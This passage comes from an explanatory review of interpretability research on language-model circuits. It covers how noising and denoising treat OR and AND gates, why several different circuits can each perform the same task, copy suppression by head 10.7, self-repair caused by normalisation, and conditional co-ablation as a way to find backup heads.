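Noising corrupts parts of a clean run. In the OR gate's clean run, x is 2 and the receiver outputs 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. Corrupting only A1 lowers x to 1, but the output is still 1 − max(0, 0) = 1. Corrupting only A2 gives the same result, so neither head appears to do anything when tested alone.

Denoising instead restores parts of a corrupted run, in which x and the output both start at 0. Restoring either A1 or A2 alone raises both x and the output to 1, which is the gate's whole effect, so denoising finds both branches.

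The results reverse for the AND gate. Corrupting either head changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising detects both heads. Restoring only one head leaves x at 1 and the output at 0, so denoising detects neither. Both interventions detect the senders of an ADDER gate, because each sender changes the sum regardless of the other's value.

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, and their results on an OR gate depend on how they search. ACDC, a widely used tool, removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal makes little difference. It therefore discards whichever of A1 and A2 it tests first and keeps the other. Faster methods estimate every effect from gradients, with all other connections intact. At x = 2 the OR function is flat, so these methods give both heads a score of about zero and leave both out of the circuit.

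By the same logic, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, which they define as one whose removal does the most damage, contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate.

Their example is a model that computes (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4). If each gate contributes 1 when it is on, the full model scores 2, and the possible circuits compare as follows:

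| Circuit | Score on its own | Model's score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 |

The circuit in the top row reproduces the full behaviour, but half of the behaviour remains when it is removed. The circuit in the middle row is necessary but not sufficient. Only the full set meets the stricter completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, because ablating A3 from both the circuit and the model would reveal if A4 were missing from the circuit.

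A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour will tend to drop the spare branch of every OR gate, because the other branch is enough. High faithfulness does not rule out this omission.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 small by running both noising and denoising on the name task. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. The effects of removing edges roughly matched these labels. Removing one OR edge changed the output little, removing a second AND edge into the same receiver added little to the damage from the first, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

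The OR edges into a receiver almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This may be relevant to the greedy search by Wang and colleagues, since all four sets listed in their appendix contained an induction head. The labels are approximate, though, and are reliable only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. Otherwise, ADDER edges are misclassified.

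Removing circuits built from both noising and denoising did more damage than removing circuits of the same size built from noising alone, so adding denoising solves part of the problem. It helps more with overdetermination than with preemption, because denoising restores a component's value from the clean run, and a backup that the main component was suppressing contributed little in that run.

### More than one circuit for the same task

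If circuits leave out spare branches more or less arbitrarily, two searches of the same model could return different circuits that both pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, in a setting where they could check every candidate circuit. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, where it means that the data and assumptions fix a unique set of parameters. An explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers apply.

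Their networks were tiny. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues found that explanations were not unique at any step. Several circuits reproduced the network without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed. Several algorithms also passed a causal test, in which the experimenter swaps internal states and checks that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. One algorithm could fit in several places in the same network. These candidates had perfect scores, so measurement noise cannot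 explain the ties. Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation that allows accurate prediction or control might be good enough. But the claim that a behaviour depends on only one circuit requires uniqueness.

Networks of that size might be special, so evidence from pretrained language models counts for more. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that performs the name task when every other connection is set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

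The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them, or 4.1% of their union. Each picked the right name over the wrong one on every test prompt. Removing either circuit left the model with an accuracy of about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Across nine benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits found this way overlapped by between 4% and 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

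Apart from the effect of the penalty, ACDC returned substantially different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, as we would expect from the OR gate.

Their smallest circuit has three connections in a row: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of names. With everything else zeroed, the circuit may succeed because head 10.7 lowers the repeated name's score more than the other name's. If so, the circuit is sufficient through a mechanism that contributes little to the intact model's answer.

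Someone who tested the three connections one at a time would also have dismissed all of them. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two, or all three, leaves it at about 31%. The model therefore needs at least two of the three for high accuracy, whereas a plain OR gate would still work with one branch left. This pattern comes close to the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller had found undocumented, although one connection might instead be compensating only after another is removed.

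Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because they are all present and active in normal operation, whereas backups respond to damage. Their main test shows that a circuit can work when everything else is set to zero, which does not quite establish that the intact model uses it. Head 10.7 gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

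If a group of components is small enough, an experimenter can test every combination. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons in MLP layers, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets each. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the work. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", but after 18 selected neurons are removed it answers "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed. Yavuz did not test the neurons from Goodfire's demonstration, but asks more generally how much of such a group is needed and whether other neurons could do the same.

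The first study used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and ten two-option questions about capital cities. The 12 neurons were the ones that seemed to matter most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

This result is good by the usual standards, but it depends on the replacement value. When Yavuz overwrote the neurons with their own values from other capital questions, the margin stayed within about 1% of its original value. The neurons produce almost the same output on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a value of about 2.5, so zeroing them removes a constant that the model relies on. Nothing in the study suggests that they hold information about any particular capital. Calling them "necessary for the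 answer" would be true in a sense, but it would explain very little.

The second study used questions with an unstated middle step. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. The answer counts as flipped if the model then scores "Simba" above "Scar". Overwriting random neurons never flipped an answer.

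| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by either of two disjoint subsets | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 |

Flipping the answer seldom required the full group. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer in 3 of the 10 flipped chains for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Showing that changing one set of neurons changes the answer therefore leaves open whether changing a quite different set would have done the same.

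If overwriting either of two disjoint subsets changes the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", then "Scar" depends on both subsets keeping their normal values. This is evidence against the claim that the answer depends on only one of them, and it does not reveal a backup mechanism for producing "Scar".

An ADDER gate with a threshold would explain most of it. Each neuron shifts the margin a little, and the answer flips once the combined shifts exceed the margin. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets. Disjoint flipping subsets were also more common when the model's original margin was small. They appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 above it, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

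This is a small, single-author preprint covering at most 11 chains per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. The selection procedure favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz found the disjoint subsets by comparing logits and did not check what the models would write under each. On the Lion King chain, four small subsets of Qwen's neurons did produce "Simba" in generated text, but all four contained the same two neurons.

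Much of the flipping may also be due to disruption, since values from an unrelated chain removed between 85% and 92% of the margin in the median case. The counts are somewhat fragile too, because a stricter rule for ties changed Qwen's from 4 of 10 to 3 of 10. The exhaustive method is more convincing than any individual number.

### Many routes through one bottleneck

Experimenters may still be able to find a jointly necessary set. In the simple case where components only help, a set is necessary exactly when it contains at least one member of every sufficient set. If component A worked with any one of a thousand interchangeable Bs, instead of the two in the earlier three-part example, the model would have a thousand minimal circuits, and removing A alone would still disable all of them. With two entirely separate circuits, removing one essential component from each is enough. The number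 of sufficient circuits is therefore a poor predictor of how many components an experimenter has to remove. The rule for necessary sets is only a guide for real models, because they also contain components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues remove their first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain, along with the rest of the model, but the model still fails. The second circuit is therefore not an independent backup. Both circuits may need something in the 96 connections they share, or zeroing more than a thousand connections may cause damage beyond the circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal made the model fail, so the failure partly reflects how the circuits were selected.

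After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections were common to all the circuits. Those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy, and the model without them was close to guessing, so circuits that share few connections can still overlap heavily in function. The paper responds that parts of the task can be done without this core too. Searches that excluded the three connections found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they succeeded when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

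In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. They extracted 75 circuits using words of differing frequency. Circuits for rare and common words had different structures, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have detected a real difference, since they detected one in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

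When Bayat Makou and colleagues chose how aggressively to prune, removing any circuit they selected left the model with 0% accuracy on the copying task. So a search that returns a different circuit on every run can still return necessary ones. However, the selected circuits were large, holding between 2.6% and 33% of all connections. Even 2.6% is about 2,000 connections in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The 0% figure also does not measure what the model lost besides copying.

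Earlier tests of published circuits gave less clear results. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removed four circuits that researchers had found by hand, including the one for the name task. They then tested whether the damaged model's scores still varied with the intact model's from prompt to prompt, which would mean that some information about the task had survived. They detected no surviving information after removing the circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence. Some information survived the removal of each of the other three circuits, which handle the name task, comparing years and completing Python documentation.

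This standard is stricter than necessity, since a model can fail a task while its scores retain a trace of it. Passing is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a dependence that exists.

Their second, milder test helps interpret a large drop. Redundancy can explain why an ablation had no effect, but not why it had a large one. If the circuit doesn't matter to the task, a large drop could still come from an unnatural replacement value, like the zeros in the capital-city study, or from the general damage of removing so much. To control for general damage, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. Removing the published circuit was significantly worse in all four cases, so these circuits matter to their tasks even where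 they are not the whole mechanism.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues took replacement values from prompts with the key words swapped, ablating the entire model moved the score less than ablating only the circuit, both on the name task and on the comparison of years. The anomaly disappeared under zero ablation, and they concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from knocking it out.

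## The case that self-repair is partial and a by-product of ordinary computation

Several groups have traced self-repair to things a model does on every input, such as toning down confident predictions, rescaling the residual stream and dividing attention between positions. A small drop in performance after an ablation therefore need not mean that the model has a second mechanism for the same job. On ordinary text, self-repair is also usually partial, so a measurable drop remains. If both findings hold generally, an important component will normally still look important when ablated.

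The two findings are separate. A dedicated backup might restore only part of a loss, and a side effect might restore all of it.

### A head that lowers confident predictions

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues studied what the head does on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because a word that has already appeared often reappears. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that token's score, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

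The head's weights fit this description. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.70%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On web text, this changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as mean-ablating the head's direct effect did, so they attribute the other 76.9% of that effect to copy suppression.

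Copy suppression produces self-repair without any backup. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 pushes "Mary" down. After an experimenter ablates the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress. To see how much of the repair comes from this, McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). Component c's share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

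share of c = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i))

Suppose an ablation changes a suppressing head's contribution to the answer from −2.0 to −1.2 and a backup head's from 0.2 to 1.4. The changes are 0.8 and 1.2, so the suppressing head accounts for 40% of the repair even though its contribution is still negative. In GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39%. The paper attributes almost all of this to copy suppression, because on this task the name movers control how strongly both heads act. The 39% is a share of the later components' net response, not of the contribution the ablation removed.

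The rest of the response includes the backup name movers, which work differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are ablated. The signal that controls them is still unclear. When the researchers removed the direction that raises the correct name's logit from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly changed. So copy suppression accounts for a large part of the repair on this task but does not explain the backup heads.

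Head 10.7 also improves GPT-2 small's predictions when nothing has been ablated, which is enough to explain why training produced it. One theory is that the head curbs overconfidence, since its direct effect reduces the model's overconfidence while most other heads increase it. Another is that it corrects naive copying by earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues present both as speculation. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression does not require random damage during training.

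### One head at a time on ordinary text

The evidence for self-repair in 2023 came from narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on the kind of text that models train on. They used GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. For most models, they took a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, and resample-ablated one head at a time.

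For each token, they compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

A replacement output from unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so the change in direct effect is roughly the negative of the original direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.6, the self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect.

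Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, and averaging over the rest would mostly measure noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, ablating many of the later-layer heads led to self-repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was seldom complete on average, so ablating a head usually still lowered the logit noticeably.

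Proponents of this view argue that self-repair does limited damage to circuit research because it is only partial. Someone looking for a circuit mainly needs to know which components matter, and a few matter far more than the rest. A head whose measured effect shrinks from 2.0 to 0.6 will still stand out if most heads score close to zero. A borderline head may be missed, and two equally important heads can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off if the model compensates more for the loss of one than the other.

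Repair also varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it exceeded that effect, so the model did better without the head. If the logit in the example rose by 0.3 instead of falling, the self-repair would be 2.3, more than the 2.0 removed. Rushing and Nanda rejected simple rules such as "later layers restore 70%" and doubted that a single mechanism could explain all self-repair.

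Some averages also hid heads with unusual patterns. In Pythia 410M, head 20.14 had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect was only weakly related to how far the logit moved after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair the loss of such heads almost fully. Their data show that partial repair is typical, but there may also be important heads that a single ablation would miss.

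### Rescaling by the final normalisation layer

Pythia 1B showed self-repair even for heads in its last layer. In this model, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can compensate for a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation step comes after it.

That step divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when the head and other components all favour the correct token. Removing the output then shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′, which amplifies everything that is left.

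For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a correct token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 2.0 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 2.0 = 0.24 − 2.04 = −1.80. The logit falls by 1.8 instead of 2.0, so the change in scale recovers 0.2 even though no other component has responded. A 2% change in scale matters because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

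The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing a different head, in the model's last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been raising it. Because that head is in the last layer, only the rescaling can cause this increase, though an experimenter might mistake it for overcompensation by a backup.

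The share of self-repair due to normalisation is uncertain. In their summary, Rushing and Nanda put it at possibly 30%, but they calculated this by dividing normalisation's contribution by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. They also capped each token's ratio between 0 and 100%, because uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. They call the figure directional and say it may partly reflect how often rescaling restores more than the head contributed. The figure supports the claim that normalisation matters, but it does not show that 30% of all self-repair is a side effect of normalisation.

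Later measurements of renormalisation's contribution have been smaller. Ahmad and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited. They shifted the signal in one or two neurons toward its value for the opposite answer, which need not shorten the residual stream, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that normalisation contributed at most 0.21 logits on the name task in GPT-2 XL, even when many heads were zeroed. The importance of normalisation evidently depends on what the experimenter removes and how.

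### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also examined the late MLP layers, which McGrath and colleagues had found to erase less after an ablation. The pair traced this effect, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons.

One test ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia 160M and identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. On most tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit, so looking only at its total contribution would have hidden the neuron's erasure.

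A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, a single neuron made up for 10% of that head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. An experimenter therefore can't expect a few anti-erasure neurons found on one set of prompts to account for repair on another.

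Rushing and Nanda considered computing an overall percentage for anti-erasure to compare with the 30%, but did not because they judged that small changes to the set-up could alter it too much. Anecdotally, a few neurons often matched most of the net repair. But roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the strongest few can add up to more than the layer's net repair.

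### Attention that passes to another position

Self-repair also occurs within a single attention head. The head gives each available position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Removing one score therefore raises the other weights. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can hide the importance of an attention score.

In their example, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0:

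| Score removed | New weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Either score looks irrelevant when removed alone because the other position holds the same value. Here the arithmetic of softmax produces the OR gate described in the previous section.

Methods that estimate importance from gradients have the same problem. If s(j) is the weight on position j and g(j) is how strongly the output responds to that weight, then the output's sensitivity to the score at j is

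s(j) × (g(j) − weighted average of g over all positions)

In the example, g is 1 at the first two positions, and its weighted average is also 1. The sensitivity to each of their scores is therefore zero, although the output depends on at least one of them.

Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They selected cases where several positions contributed strongly, then compared the effect of removing the two largest scores at once to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In Llama 3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger. They measured the change within the attention calculation, without running the rest of the model, so later components could not have caused the difference. But their selection favours cases where redistribution can occur, so the result does not show how often redistribution affects an arbitrary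 ablation.

Replacing a head's whole output bypasses that head's softmax. Redistribution of attention matters when an experimenter ablates an earlier component that influences the head's attention scores. If that component directs attention to one of two interchangeable positions, it could look unimportant even though the head was using the information it supplied.

Edin and colleagues argue that both positions should get credit because both contribute in the intact model, while a component that starts contributing only after an ablation should not. The second position restores the output only because it already held the same information, so the redistribution of attention can be a by-product of softmax and still hide real redundancy.

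### Corrections without any damage

If self-repair is a side effect of ordinary computation, signs of the underlying processes should be visible in intact models. Work published in 2026 provides some. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (A value of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.)

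The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction scaled roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer should therefore weaken the correction, which would look like self-repair even if no component took over the layer's function.

This finding can't explain the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern. The corrections are also strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, whereas Rushing and Nanda found repair mainly in later layers. Patrawala and colleagues also compared whole layer outputs rather than contributions to the correct answer. Their results make the by-product explanation more plausible in general but don't show how much self-repair it accounts for.

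Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers successively correct a running estimate of the next token. If an early correction is missing, later layers have a larger error to reduce. On this account, the backup name movers are ordinary name movers that contribute little on Wang and colleagues' prompts because earlier heads have already written the name.

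Two observations support the view that self-repair is a by-product of ordinary computation. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names with nothing ablated. They also began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda report, anecdotally, that previous token and induction heads do not appear to be repaired, and they regard the S-inhibition heads as evidence of more specialised circuits. They do not claim that all self-repair is a by-product.

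### Why an average does not settle the matter for a circuit

The main objection to this case is that repair can be partial on average over ordinary text but complete in a particular circuit. Ablating the name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, and Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be lossless on some narrow tasks. Researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks like these. Even the top-2% measure averages over many different contexts in which a head is active, so full repair of one behaviour could go undetected.

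Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, increased as a model was trained further on the name task. The paper suggests that the number of backup heads grew, but its evidence is preliminary and covers only one head.

The most detailed later evidence comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, by Gupta and colleagues. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, setting the strength of each ablation to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then divided the repair by source, using 2,000 new prompts. In the table, a negative fall means that the model preferred the correct name more strongly after the ablation.

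| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Repair from weaker copy suppression | Repair from other heads and MLPs | Repair from normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
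| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The three smaller models slightly overcompensated for the damage. The three larger ones repaired only part of it, and the 12B model still lost about two-thirds of the removed contribution. So on this task, the claim that repair is partial holds only for the larger models, and the objection stands for the smaller ones. A result from GPT-2 small is therefore a poor guide to how much repair to expect in a bigger model, even on the same task.

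The sources of repair differ just as much. At 410M, weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair, as the by-product account would predict. At 1B it accounted for none, and a single attention head produced at least 90% of the positive response among the other heads. That head looks like a backup, but the measurement can't confirm this because Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads per model as copy suppressors. Any other head that reduced its opposition would be grouped with true backups.

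In a follow-up test at 1B, holding that one head at its normal output changed the result by only 0.10 logits, and the model's output still favored the correct name slightly more than before the ablation. Also holding the two copy suppression heads at their normal outputs produced a drop of 0.82 logits, about the full amount the ablation removed. Most likely, the copy suppression heads suppressed less when the other head could not respond, so the model had more than one way to compensate for the same ablation.

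The by-product mechanisms also differ in how much they can restore. Heads that suppress the answer can restore only what they were subtracting, unless they start to support it, as head 10.7 did slightly after the name mover knockout. Normalisation multiplies the remaining logit difference by a positive number, so it can strengthen a preference for "Mary" but cannot reverse a preference for "John". Neither mechanism would have kept GPT-2 small's logit difference near 3.4 if nothing else in the model had been promoting "Mary".

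## The case that backups can be found and removed together

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the name movers and then measuring every other head again. If a second round of measurement works in general, researchers can account for self-repair by adding a few steps to the usual procedure. They would ablate the known circuit, look for components that have become more important, add those to the circuit, and ablate the enlarged set all at once. If the model now relies on a component to produce the answer, ablating that component too should weaken the answer, so a second ablation should expose it.

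### Measuring each head twice

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this idea into a ranking. The researcher supplies a primary set S, which contains the components already known to produce the behaviour. On the name task, S is the three name movers, and the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small are candidates. The procedure for a candidate head u has three steps:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record how the logits change.
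2. Ablate all of S, then ablate u as well, and record how the logits change when u goes.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

score of u = E(change from ablating u after S) − E(change from ablating u alone)

E measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. E is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities stay the same. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Scoring all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter model took about six minutes on one GPU.

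Because of the subtraction, a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its answer depends on a primary component P and a backup B:

| Ablated | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| P | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| P and B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ablating B alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1. With P already ablated, ablating B lowers it by 1.8, from 2.8 to 1.0. The extra 1.7 is the interaction between the two components, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for (2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1). With only two tokens, E is p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the logit difference, where p is the intact model's probability for the correct token. Here p is about 0.95, so B's score is 0.045 × (1.8² − 0.1²), or about 0.15.

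Squaring the change discards its direction, so a high score means only that a head has a larger effect than before, whether it now supports the right answer or opposes it. A head that opposes the answer less after the ablation has a smaller effect, so its score is negative. The ranking is designed to find components whose effect grows, and it would miss the weakening of copy suppression to which McDougall and colleagues attributed much of the repair on this task.

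When S has several members, u can interact with each of them and with every combination of them. Gong and colleagues prove that the effect of u after the removal of S is the sum of all these terms. For two primaries, P1 and P2:

effect of u after S = I(u) + I(u, P1) + I(u, P2) + I(u, P1, P2)

I(u) is the effect of ablating u alone, and each other term is the part of a joint effect that smaller combinations leave out. The last term can contain the whole effect. For example, if any one of P1, P2 and B is enough for a score of 3, ablating any two leaves the score unchanged, and ablating all three lowers it by 3. Testing B alongside one primary at a time would therefore miss it, whereas ablating both primaries first exposes it. The higher terms matter little in GPT-2 small, where a version of the score limited to pairs found the known backups almost as well, though it needed twice as many runs.

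### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model can miss a backup completely. They construct a model with this output:

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 when the primary set is intact and 0 when it is gone, b is the backup's activation (normally 1, and 0 after ablation), and w is the push toward the right answer. Another component, n, is also active but is not in the formula.

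While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of n. Any score based only on a component's own activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for both. Once q is 0, ablating the backup removes the push toward the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that real backups are hidden this well. Before any ablation, the eight known backups in GPT-2 small together contribute 0.57 logits directly.

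### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on 96 prompts, treating the eight backup heads identified by Wang and colleagues as the correct answers. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
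| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Many heads that matter after the ablation also mattered before it, and subtracting the earlier effect lowers their rank. The same subtraction raised the best gradient method from 0.665 to 0.938, so the gain doesn't depend on the measure of importance. The result also held for four kinds of replacement value, with AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974.

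The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but still has many errors near the top. Its first eight heads include only four of the eight known backups, and its first twenty include about six.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would make the same late heads more important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far their removal moved the logits. Ablating these sets first gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads the experimenter removes, and the amount of damage does not explain it.

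Normalisation was another possible explanation, since it can produce self-repair without any other component responding. When the researchers held every normalisation factor at its intact value, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads because they contributed more after the same ablation. Ranking heads by the increase in their direct contribution gives an AUC of 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list without ablating the name movers. They found five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of these were on the original list. On the new list, conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

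For this circuit, a researcher who understood the primary heads could have found good backup candidates in the intact model, without a second ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93 on the original eight, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. The proof doesn't cover the first ranking, because that ranking compares heads with one another, and the second requires knowing what a name mover does.

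### Choosing what to remove first

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from, which Gong and colleagues list as a limitation. Single ablations cannot identify this set in the overdetermined cases that worried Mueller.

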